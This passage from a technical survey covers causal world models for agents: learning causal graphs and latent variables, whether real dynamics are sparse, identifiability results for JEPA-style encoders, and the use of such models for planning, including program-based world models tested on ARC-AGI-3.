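Sharing made learning much faster. In a StarCraft task with 66 variables, CDL took about 12 minutes to find a graph, while the class-based method took about one. In a small game about a mouse looking for food, the class-based method recovered the true graph exactly, while four other methods got 90 to 95 percent of possible arrows right.

Yu and colleagues also compared their model with a copy that shared predictors within each class but included every possible arrow in its graph. In an artificial environment with five blocks, the two predicted ordinary test data about equally well, with log-likelihoods of 19.5 and 19.8 (higher is better). When the blocks started from unfamiliar states, the causal model's score fell to 13.5 and the dense copy's fell to about minus 40 million, because the copy made confident predictions that were badly wrong. CDL, which used a causal graph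 but didn't share predictors, also fell to about minus 5 million. The researchers suggest that a graph removes misleading correlations but doesn't make up for having too little data about many variables at once, and that sharing predictors helps with this. They had deliberately built misleading correlations into the environment, so the test favoured causal methods.

### Graphs that change with the situation

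A fixed graph needs an arrow for every influence that could occur. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they collide, but any two may eventually collide, so a fixed graph connects them all. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) instead learns a local graph, which contains only the influences active in the current state. Its model is a transformer, a network in which each object's prediction draws on other objects through adjustable connections called attention. The model switches each connection fully on or off depending on the state. Training removes as many connections as possible while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model.

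In a simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, SPARTAN's local graphs had on average 1.2 wrong arrows, compared with 6.3 for an ordinary transformer and 8.8 for a model with one fixed graph. When the researchers removed objects that did not influence the prediction, SPARTAN's error changed less than the other two models' errors. In a version of the video game Pong, where the true graph hardly varies, the fixed-graph model was also robust, with its error changing by 22 percent, compared with 1,140 percent for the transformer. SPARTAN comes without a proof that it finds the right graph when the set of objects varies, and in both simulations it received each object already separated from the rest of the image.

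An ordinary transformer's attention weights can't simply be read as a causal graph, because the model can give weight to an object that is not needed for the prediction. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) avoids using them as causal explanations because the network's layers mix information from different inputs. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes its attention-based "causality scores" as learned measures of relevance, not identified causal effects.

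The agent can also help discover when the graph changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, use the example of a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. Their system assigns each state to one of a few learned categories, or meta states, each with its own graph. In the door example, only the graph for the unlocked door would have an arrow from pushing to opening. The agent is rewarded for intervening where the system is most uncertain about the arrows, and the system uses the results to update each arrow's probability. Zhao, Li and colleagues prove that interventions can determine a meta state's graph if, for every arrow, some intervention sets the variable at one end but not the other. Too few meta states hurt performance, while extra ones mostly duplicated existing graphs.

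They tested the method in a chemical environment whose graph changes with the state, and corrupted the values of some objects. With two corrupted objects, the method predicted 63 percent of outcomes correctly in one version of the environment and 52 percent in another, compared with about 35 percent in both for CDL, which uses a fixed graph. FCDL, an earlier method with changing graphs, reached 58 and 51 percent, but results varied by 7 to 14 points between runs, so the advantage over FCDL is uncertain. Checking arrows by intervention clearly helped in the first version, where accuracy fell to 48 percent without it, but made almost no difference in the second. The theory also assumes that the agent can set state variables directly, such as making the door open. A real robot can change most variables only through its actions, and the researchers acknowledge that some states may be impossible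 to reach.

More recent work makes the graph even more specific. In *WhatIf*, it depends on the action as well as the state. *Causal Process Models* (2025) trains an agent to build a new graph at each step by choosing which objects to connect. In all these methods, the state helps determine which arrows are active, so an unfamiliar state can activate the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues noted this weakness in 2022 and compared CDL with Neural Production Systems, which picks one cause for each variable according to the current state. The accuracy of Neural Production Systems fell from 88 percent on ordinary states to 36 percent on altered ones, while CDL's stayed at 97 percent.

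### Are real dynamics sparse?

A graph is sparse if it has few of the arrows it could have. The CMI test doesn't assume sparsity, but CDL gains nothing if everything in the graph is connected. Methods such as SPARTAN and the curious agent assume sparsity by penalising arrows. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that the assumption is reasonable for everyday life, because most objects in a scene are stationary and interactions usually involve only a few of them. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, a learner with unlimited data could find the graph without a preference for sparsity, but this preference helps when data is limited.

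Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked the assumption on eight standard simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run or catching a ball in a cup. They didn't have to learn the graphs, because they could use the simulator to calculate the Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each current variable would alter each next-step variable. A missing arrow in the graph always gives a zero in this table. They collected a million steps per task from trained agents and looked for entries that were zero at every step.

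Few entries were always zero. Four of the tasks had none, and in the others they made up 5 to 19 percent of the entries linking state variables. No entry linking an action to a state variable was always zero. One explanation that would fit these counts is that the always-zero entries come only from coordinates that affect nothing but themselves, such as how far the robot has run. One such coordinate among 18 variables leaves 17 zeros, the number found in both running tasks.

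Many more entries were zero some of the time. When a simulated finger spins an object, the two affect each other only while they touch. In the ball-and-cup task, more entries were zero when the string was slack than when it was taut. These patterns tended to last several steps and then change abruptly, usually within 50 steps in episodes of up to 1,000.

The researchers then trained an ordinary neural network to predict the next state. Its Jacobian had orders of magnitude fewer zeros than the simulator's, so the network was using inputs that had no real influence at that moment. Penalising all the entries of the Jacobian produced more zeros but worse predictions. Penalising only the entries that were zero in the simulator produced more zeros without harming predictions, but this requires knowing in advance which entries should be zero.

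These results favour local graphs over fixed sparse ones for this kind of task. They are weaker evidence about a household robot, because each benchmark contains one mechanism and at most an object or two, with no irrelevant variables such as clocks or drifting markers, and the parts of a single body naturally affect one another. The test for sparsity was also strict, since any influence above 10⁻¹⁵ counted as a link, whereas a CMI threshold would discard many weak links. The data came only from skilled agents, which may never reach some situations where the pattern of links differs.

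When a method penalises arrows, it is hard to choose how strong the penalty should be. Pandaram and colleagues suggest aiming for the average sparsity of the real dynamics, but this differs between tasks and is normally unknown. A penalty that is too strong is most likely to remove arrows that matter only occasionally. Wang and colleagues saw this with the robot arm, where a rival method that penalised arrows found 46 percent of the real ones, compared with CDL's 61 percent. The rival method used the constantly moving markers to improve its predictions slightly, and dropped the fixed cube that sometimes blocked the arm.

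## Can causal variables be found in raw images?

The graph-learning methods above need named variables, but a robot with a camera gets pixels. Suppose the camera looks down on a table with a red block, a blue block and the robot's gripper. One pixel may show the red block now and bare table a moment later, so it has no fixed meaning. When the block slides, it changes hundreds of pixels together, but no pixel makes another one change. Kori and Russo therefore don't look for a causal graph among pixels. The graph should instead connect properties such as a block's position, colour and mass, which the model has to infer from the images.

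A latent state can contain all the information about these properties and still mix them up. Suppose a model stores two facts about the red block, its position p and its shade c. It could store p and c separately, or it could store p + c and p − c. Each pair determines the other, so a network can predict equally well from either, and the training loss doesn't favour keeping p and c separate. But raising p + c while holding p − c fixed changes both the block's position and its shade. Real latent states may have hundreds of numbers, each combining mass, position and colour in some nonlinear way. A conditional independence test on such numbers would produce a graph whose nodes are mixtures of these properties.

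Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, measured this gap on one simulated control task. They could reconstruct the true state almost perfectly from the latent state of PLDM, an existing world model (R² was 0.989, where 1 is perfect). But even the best pairing of latent numbers with true variables gave an average correlation of only 0.485.

### Differences that don't matter

No amount of data can determine some features of a latent state, but this can be harmless. Kori and Russo give the example of two models that represent each block with its own slot, a list of numbers. One model puts the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, and the other does the reverse. If the second model also swaps everything that refers to the slots, so that "push the red block" acts on slot 2, the two models make identical predictions and decisions.

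A model is identifiable up to an equivalence if any two candidates that imply the same data distribution differ only by changes agreed to be harmless. Swapping slots or measuring position in inches instead of centimetres is usually harmless. The right equivalence depends on what the model is for. Replacing the block's position p and colour c with p + c and p − c is harmless for predicting the next image, but not for moving the block without repainting it.

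### Entities, attributes and arrows

Kori and Russo define a causal world model as having four components. An inference model turns an image into entities, their attributes and the relations between them, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. A transition model predicts how these change after an action, and a prediction model turns the result back into an image. A utility function rates actions and states against the agent's goal. Finding the causal variables and their graph involves three problems, and existing theory leaves a different ambiguity in each.

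| Problem | On the table | What may remain undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the entities | Which parts of the image are the red block, the blue block and the gripper? | Which slot holds which entity |
| Finding their attributes | Where is the red block, and what colour is it? | Shifts, rescalings and mixtures within one entity |
| Finding the arrows | Does the red block's position affect the blue block's motion? | The direction of some arrows, if the data come only from observation |

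A model that solves one of these problems can fail at the next. For example, it can separate the two blocks perfectly and still mix position with colour inside each slot. The solutions must also be consistent with each other. If the inference model swaps the blocks but the transition model doesn't, the world model will predict that a command to push the red block moves the blue one. Kori and Russo offer this as a way to organise the subject, and give no algorithm or experiments. They also assume there are no hidden confounders, such as the ice that only the driver could see.

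### What prediction recovers in a Gaussian world

The best-developed theory concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training compares embeddings instead of pixels. An encoder could minimize the training loss by giving every image the same embedding. LeJEPA, a version from 2025, prevents this by pushing the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which is equally wide in every direction.

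Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked what such an encoder must learn. In their setting, the world has independent variables z, each with a Gaussian distribution, and each drifts according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. An unknown nonlinear process turns z into an image. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are exactly Gaussian and successive embeddings are as close as possible, the embedding must equal Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Any bending or warping of the true variables has been undone.

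The proof works because nonlinear features are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A purely quadratic feature of it has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. An encoder that makes successive embeddings as similar as possible therefore can't include any nonlinear features.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse result that among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only the Gaussian guarantees linear recovery. They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, but never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from recordings of a trained agent. Those recordings broke several assumptions at once, because the angles were not Gaussian and the two joints changed at different rates. This is discouraging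 for anyone hoping to learn from ordinary robot data, and the researchers suggest collecting data that looks more like a random walk.

Even in the ideal case, the rotation can turn p and c into p + c and p − c (each divided by √2). Rotation does not change the distribution of the embeddings, so no statistic of that distribution can reveal the mixing. Klindt and colleagues show that the mixing does not harm planning when rotation leaves the cost unchanged, as with the distance to a goal. It does matter when a controller must change one variable without changing the others.

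In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) remove the rotation by looking at which parts of the observation each latent number affects. If position affects one set of observed variables and colour affects another, each mixture of the two affects both sets. Their method therefore picks the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latent numbers and observed variables. They prove that this recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set and the effects don't cancel out. Raw pixels can easily violate the first condition. If both blocks can appear anywhere in the frame, each of them affects every pixel at some point, so their sets are identical.

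### What actions add

Klindt and colleagues' theorem doesn't include actions, so it can't show that a model has learned what actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to worlds of the form z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where the matrices A and B determine how the current state z and the action a affect the next state z′. Their model predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action. They prove that, under two conditions, the model recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to one shared rotation.

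One condition limits how much predictability can vary across the state. Each direction in the space of variables has a share of its variance that the current state and action can predict, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the most predictable direction is 90 percent predictable, for example, every other direction must be more than 81 percent predictable. Otherwise a nonlinear feature of an easily predicted variable might be easier to predict than some other variable, and the encoder could do better by storing the feature instead of that variable. In experiments, recovery of the variables improved smoothly as the data crossed this boundary, so the condition, though sufficient, is probably stricter than necessary.

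The other condition, a version of coverage, is that the recorded actions must vary in every direction in any given state. Zhang and colleagues consider a recorded policy that follows a fixed rule plus random exploration with standard deviation σ. They construct a model whose error on freely varied actions is 1/σ² times its error on the recorded ones. With σ at 0.1, an error too small to notice in training would be 100 times larger when a planner tried something new. With no exploration, their trained models recovered the state well and accurately predicted the effects of recorded actions, but predicted the effects of other actions badly.

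Liu and colleagues show that actions can also remove the leftover rotation. They drop the Gaussian requirement on the state and instead require actions to change each variable's behaviour in sufficiently different ways. With d variables, the proof needs 2d + 1 such actions. Each latent number then corresponds to one true variable, though perhaps on a stretched scale. In simulations, the average correlation between matched variables rose from 0.86 with five action settings to 0.96 with fifty. The arrows were harder to find, and even with correlations around 0.96, the learned graph's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false arrows, reached only about 0.70.

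Zhang's and Liu's proofs both assume that each observation reveals the whole state. A still image doesn't show a block's mass or velocity, so a model that sees one frame at a time isn't guaranteed to recover them. When Liu and colleagues removed more and more of the observation in a simulation, the average correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

### Causal-JEPA: hiding whole objects

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) rely on an existing encoder to split each video frame into object slots, and they keep it fixed during training. They worry that a predictor can do well by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring the other objects. Their system, C-JEPA, makes this harder by hiding an object's slots in every recent frame except the earliest, which identifies the object. If one ball suddenly changes direction, for example, its path is a clue to where a hidden ball was.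 The model learns to fill in the hidden history and predict the future of every object. After training, it receives the full history.

Nam and colleagues tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of interacting objects with questions about them. On counterfactual questions, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy from 47.7 to 68.8 percent. With a different encoder, hiding two slots raised it from 41.1 to 60.2 percent, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1 percent. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a block to a target, hiding slots raised the success rate from 76.0 to 88.7 percent, close to the 91.3 percent of a model whose input was about 100 times larger.

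The CLEVRER gain is only indirect evidence of counterfactual prediction. C-JEPA extends the actual video from 128 frames to 160, but it never simulates the altered scene that a counterfactual question describes. A separate network, trained on questions of the same kind, answers the questions from the resulting object tracks. The gain shows that masking produces tracks that help this network answer better.

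Hiding an object from the model also doesn't change the world. Nam and colleagues prove that the best prediction of a hidden object must use the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about it, and this set may include variables that aren't its causes. In the vacuum world with the warning lamp, if the dirt in cell 1 is hidden from the model, the model should use the lamp to predict it, even though the dirt causes the light. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and use "causal" for predictive dependencies that run forward in time and persist under masking, "rather than claims of causal identifiability".

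*Do-JEPA* replaces the masking with an intervention. It saves the state of a simulator, runs it forward once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and trains the model to predict the difference. With the same object slots from Push-T, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 12 percent compared with C-JEPA-style masking. The masked model was no better than chance at predicting what would respond to an action. The paper also tested, in a synthetic system, whether a preference for sparse effects is enough to identify which variable an action directly affects. A model with only that preference chose an irrelevant variable in every test case, while one trained on the immediate differences between paired runs chose correctly in 99.95 percent. The method is hard to apply to real robots because they can't return to exactly the same state for a second run.

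### CausalVAE: adding a graph to an existing model

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) inserts a module between a world model's encoder and its transition model. The module converts the latent state into independent noise factors, combines them according to a learned matrix of arrows, and decodes the result into a revised latent state. A penalty on the matrix is zero only when the arrows form no loops. The design comes from CausalVAE, an earlier method for data without a time dimension.

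Training has three stages. The encoder and transition model first learn as usual. They are then frozen while the module trains, and finally the transition model trains again on a blend of the original and revised latent states. The system doesn't find its causal variables from images alone, because in the middle stage the module also learns to match the simulator's true state, such as the positions and velocities of objects, where this is available. The proof that the method finds the right graph depends on these labels to fix what each latent number means. In one test, training without the labels cut the share of real next states that the model identified correctly from 91 to 9 percent.

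To test counterfactual prediction, Ding and colleagues take a recorded moment, change a variable in the simulator (for example, by shifting one object sideways) and run the simulator to get the true result. The model then ranks a set of candidate futures that includes this result. The main score, CF-H@1, is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the true result first. The researchers added the module to eight world models and tested each on four benchmarks: three bodies attracting one another by gravity (Physics), a chemical environment, and two block-pushing tasks.

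| Benchmark | Average CF-H@1 without module | Average with module | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 12.4 | 23.7 | 7 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 28.3 | 5 of 8 |
| 2D Shapes | 45.3 | 48.2 | 4 of 8 |
| 3D Cubes | 25.8 | 26.9 | 5 of 8 |

Ding and colleagues report an average gain of 102.5 percent on Physics, the mean of eight relative gains. Most of it comes from two models that started very low, at 11.0 and 10.5, and both rose to 41.0. The median gain was about 41 percent, and even the best models got most questions wrong. Many of the errors were near misses. The model that started at 11.0 had a mean reciprocal rank of 53.5 percent (a score that gives full marks for first place and half for second), so it must have ranked the true result second in at least 86 percent of its failures. In those cases, the result it ranked first may have been the one that would have followed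 without the change.

On the other benchmarks, the gains were small on average and varied widely between models. One model in the 2D task rose from 33.0 to 54.8, while the best Chemistry model fell from 52.6 to 35.9. The module could also make ordinary prediction worse. Another Chemistry model identified the real next state 99.5 percent of the time without the module, but only 16.0 percent with it. Each comparison used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

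Causal structure may also account for only a small part of the Physics gain. In a breakdown for one model, CF-H@1 rose from 11.5 to 31.0 with the module and the full training procedure. The same procedure without the module reached 27.7, so the graph contributed at most a few points. The main results give only 15.0 for this model with the module, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot. Gravity is also an awkward test for such a graph, because each body pulls on the others and a graph without loops can't have arrows in both directions between two bodies.

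## How are these models used for planning, and does causal structure help?

A planner uses a world model to compare actions before taking any of them. One way is to search over sequences of actions. One such method, the cross-entropy method, draws random sequences, runs each through the model, keeps those with the highest predicted return, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to the ones it kept. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) plan a robot arm's movements this way in *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, using ten rounds of 128 sequences and keeping the best 32 each time. In model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and searches again. A bad prediction about the tenth step then does little harm, because the agent will have replanned several times by then.

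Tree search starts from the current state and branches on each available action, so sequences that begin the same way share their first steps. MuZero spends most of its search on promising branches and estimates the value of a position instead of following every branch to the end of the game.

Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts in advance, so each decision takes little compute, but the agent can't plan further when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Some agents combine a trained policy with planning at decision time. The method in *Second Thoughts* (2026) searches for a better plan than the policy's, then compares it with repeated rollouts of the policy's plan to check that the improvement isn't random variation. All these rollouts come from the same world model, so a bias in that model can still mislead the agent.

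### Compounding errors and model exploitation

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose the model adds an error of at most e at each step, and each step multiplies any error already present by at most L. After k steps, the error can be as large as

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If e is 1 cm and the rollout lasts 16 steps, as in Dreamer, the error can reach 16 cm when L is 1 and 87 cm when L is 1.2. When L is 0.8, it never exceeds 5 cm, however long the rollout. Dynamics are contractive when L is below 1, like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without this property small errors can grow very quickly. In practice e also tends to grow. Zidan and colleagues explain that this is because a long rollout drifts into states unlike those in the training data.

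Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, can prevent some of the worst growth in error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested learned models on long rollouts, stopping only if the numbers became too large for the computer to store, and found that layer normalisation greatly reduced the largest errors in all 18 test set-ups.

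A planner makes prediction errors more harmful because it tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the model will overestimate the best-looking of 10 plans by about 15 points, and the best-looking of 256 by about 28. Searching more plans therefore raises the chosen plan's estimated value but not its true value. This is called model exploitation. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a planner can prefer the wrong action even when the usual accuracy scores look acceptable.

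*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in the real environment. Similar results hold for large sets of policies that don't change over time. But the definition counts even tiny reversals, and the proof doesn't show that a planner would find one. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to be safe when small reversals are tolerated.

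Besides keeping rollouts short, engineers often train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. This helps with actions missing from the data, where nothing forces the predictions to agree, but it doesn't help with confounding. If all the models were trained on data from the driver who could see the ice, they would all estimate the risk of skidding under hard braking at 12.5 percent, when it is really 42.5 percent.

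### What a causal graph could add

Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that, with enough data, an agent that sees the full state can learn the effects of its own actions without a causal graph. A graph might still improve planning by showing which variables the agent can ignore, such as the clock in a room with two doors. It could also limit what the agent has to relearn. When the vacuum cleaner's motor wears out, only the functions for the dirt change, so a model with separate functions can keep the one for position. If the agent is unsure about an arrow in the graph, it can choose an action that tests that arrow.

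If this is right, causal structure should help most when data are scarce or when the agent considers combinations of actions it has never tried. Madapathi tested this in simulated systems with known causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. During training, random actions set one variable at a time. The planner then received six candidate actions, simulated each for three steps, rejected any it predicted would push a certain variable past a safety limit, and chose the best of the rest. If none was left, it did nothing. The score measures how often the planner chose an unsafe action, scaled so that 0 matches a planner that uses the true equations and 1 matches one that assumes actions have no effect.

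| Planner's model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned causal graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Same model with every arrow | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal graph over learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model had its clearest advantage when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In those tests, a version that kept every arrow in its graph did only about as well as the best unstructured model, so the advantage came from removing arrows. When actions set one of 10 variables, the causal model's lead was within the noise. With only 500 training steps instead of 10,000, the causal model still had every arrow, but it did better than the unstructured models on two-variable actions.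 A separate predictor for each variable therefore seems to help when data are scarce, even without a sparse graph.

For the unstructured models in the table, Madapathi overwrote the predictions for variables that an action sets directly, so the models only had to predict the indirect effects. All of them did worse without this correction. An engineer who knows which variables each action sets can therefore get part of the apparent benefit of causal structure with an unstructured model.

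The last row shows what can go wrong when a model also has to learn the variables. To simulate an action on the third variable, this model set its third latent number, but nothing in training had made the two correspond. Penalising arrows between these mixed-up variables worsened the score for setting one of 10 variables from 0.35 to 0.68.

These simulations suited the causal model unusually well because their equations had the form it assumes and the actions had known targets. Even so, a model given the true graph scored 0.24 in the first test, hardly better than the 0.25 with a learned graph. Most of the remaining error came from noisy observations and imperfectly learned functions. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. In the earlier version, the model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the test required only the prediction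 that setting a variable changes that variable.

*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) provides some support for the prediction about scarce data. Its method estimates a probability for each arrow in the causal graph. In simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, it did better than larger models early in training and at least as well later. But smaller models often do better with little data even without a causal graph, so this comparison can't show how much of the early lead came from the graph.

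### Using the graph to explore

Cao and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which data to collect. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), is based on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has. Empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent can achieve between its action and the next state. In the textbook vacuum world, a robot in cell 1 when the cell is dirty can produce three different next states: Left changes nothing, Right moves the robot, and Suck cleans the cell. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. When the cell is clean, Left and Suck both change nothing, so empowerment falls to 1 bit.

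ECL first trains a dense model, then learns a graph with either the tests from Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) or a penalty on arrows. It then trains an exploration policy to find actions that give more empowerment under the causal model than under the dense one. In practice, the policy favors actions where the two models' predictions differ most. ECL uses the resulting data to revise the graph and repeats the process. When it plans for a task with the cross-entropy method, it adds a curiosity bonus to the reward if the dense model predicts a transition better than the causal one, since such transitions may reveal a missing arrow.

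With four random seeds per experiment, ECL learned slightly more accurate graphs than CDL. On the hardest of three graphs in the chemical environment, F1 scores were 0.97 for ECL, 0.94 for CDL and 0.98 for a third method, GRADER. ECL and CDL were both almost perfect on the two easier graphs. ECL also earned more reward than CDL and two dense models in the chemical environment, the robot-arm tasks and a small grid where objects push one another.

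ECL's higher reward probably doesn't come mainly from its better graph. When Cao and colleagues removed the curiosity bonus in the chemical tasks, ECL's reward was only comparable to CDL's. In the pushing environment, the true graph connects everything, so ECL can't have gained by ignoring irrelevant variables. ECL also outperformed DreamerV3 on three control tasks with camera images, but it used an image encoder from another method, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. ECL isn't designed for environments whose dynamics change, so these experiments can't show whether an agent can reuse unchanged mechanisms.

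### Object-based inputs and "causal attention"

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents an agent called STICA. It splits each camera image into object slots and a fixed background, predicts how the slots will change, and trains an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts. The actor and critic estimate the probability that each object matters for the decision, and pay more attention to objects with higher probabilities. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this "causal attention", but explain that they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens (the network's units of input), not causal inference.

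STICA had an average return of 11.9 across eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot with a first-person view heads for goals or buttons among obstacles. DreamerV3 averaged 10.2, and TWM, a transformer world model without object slots, averaged 8.4. DreamerV3 did better on one of the simplest tasks, with 19.1 against STICA's 13.6. In a separate test where the agent had to push an object to a target, STICA succeeded 33 percent of the time and DreamerV3 16 percent. All these results are averages of three runs, and the Safety Gym returns leave out the benchmark's penalties for unsafe behaviour.

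Nishimoto and Matsubara also tested STICA with parts removed on two of the Safety Gym tasks. Using object slots only in the world model was only marginally better than TWM. Performance improved noticeably when the actor and critic also processed the slots with transformers, and substantially more with causal attention. Most of the gain therefore came from how the agent chose actions, not from better predictions of their effects. The attention scores may have helped by filtering out irrelevant objects, as a causal graph could. But the researchers only looked at where the networks attended, and didn't change an object to see whether the right decision changed too.

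### Planning after an unknown change

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) addresses how an agent should plan when it doesn't know what has changed in its environment. Its example is a delivery rover that a company trains in a city with mild weather and then sends somewhere icy. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation.

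Ceriscioli and Mohan treat each possible change, σ, as an intervention on one or more functions in the causal model. The other functions stay the same. The agent's belief b then covers combinations of states and changes. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o′ | s′) Σₛ b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ).

For the vacuum cleaner, σ could be an intact motor that always works or a worn one that works 80 percent of the time. If both are equally likely at first, three successes raise the probability of an intact motor to 66 percent, and a single failure lowers it to zero. These results don't change the robot's beliefs about how it moves. Because the plan takes future beliefs into account, the robot may also try an action just to find out what has changed, if the information is worth the reward it gives up.

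In an ordinary POMDP with a limited horizon, the expected return of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the possible states, so it is a linear function of the belief. The best achievable return at each belief is the highest of these linear functions, which gives a convex surface made of flat pieces. Standard algorithms rely on this shape to keep planning manageable, and some kinds of uncertainty about the transition model destroy it. Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem shows that the shape is preserved when the uncertainty is about which intervention has occurred.

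This is a theoretical result with no experiments. The agent has to start with the correct causal model and a set of possible changes that includes the real one. Exact planning in POMDPs is slow even without changes, and tracking the changes makes the belief larger.

### World models written as programs

Language models can plan in text, but their information about a particular environment may be incomplete or wrong. In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), Gkountouras and colleagues gave a language model a separate simulator. They learned causal variables from an environment, linked them to descriptions in words, and let the language model query the simulator for the effects of possible actions. This worked better than having a language model predict the effects itself, especially for long plans. Current language models can also write such simulators themselves.

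*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and has to work out the rules and the goal in as few actions as possible. Tycho lets a language model write a Python program for each game, with functions that set up the starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting screen and decide whether the level is won or lost. Like a structural causal model, the program has explicit rules that can be read, changed and run from any state. A search algorithm can then use the program to look for a winning sequence of actions.

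Tycho checks a program by replaying the actions taken so far and comparing the predicted screens with the real ones. A perfect match shows only that the program is consistent with those actions, since another program could match equally well but make a different prediction for an untried action. In one game, a program had matched everything seen so far and predicted that the player could safely step onto a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The step was safe, but the patrol exploded. After correcting the rule, the system found a 12-action route that completed the level.

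An agent can also choose an action to test a rule. In another game, the program's rule was that every piston extends downwards, and a search of all 6,888 states reachable under that rule found no solution. The agent then guessed that pistons extend away from whatever they are attached to. The first action of the new plan confirmed the direction, and the twelfth confirmed that a piston could carry a piece upwards through a barrier. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

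More accurate programs did not always lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The score, out of 100, rewards finishing levels in few actions. The match rate is the share of screen changes that the program predicted correctly before the action.

| Version | Score | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.1 | – |
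| Agent writes the program | 85.4 | 14% |
| Agent can ask a specialist to write it | 88.5 | 16% |
| Automatic repair after errors | 83.1 | 88% |

Each version ran only once, and the differences between the three versions with programs could depend on which games were in the set. Still, a high match rate isn't enough. In one game, the version with a specialist had a program that reproduced every observed move, but the agent misunderstood the goal and took 314 actions without completing a level.

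Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2). All four averaged at least 98.7 in every version, including the one without a program. The agent could now send several actions at once and stop if the screen didn't match the program's prediction, which limits the damage from a wrong rule.

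Programs still saved some actions. The two GPT models used 2 to 6 percent fewer actions with a program than without one. The Claude models rarely used a program on their own, but with automatic repair they needed 6 to 14 percent fewer actions, at roughly three times the cost. For GPT-6.2 Sol, playing all 25 games cost an average of $26 without a program and $35 when the agent wrote its own program.

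## Must an agent that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

In the latest ARC-AGI-3 tests, language models played almost perfectly whether or not they had written a world model as a program. They may not need a world model, or training may already have given them one in another form. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture and training.

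The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep succeeding as its surroundings change, an agent must account for whatever directly affects its success, the causes of those things, and so on back through everything that influences the outcome.

### Decisions under known shifts

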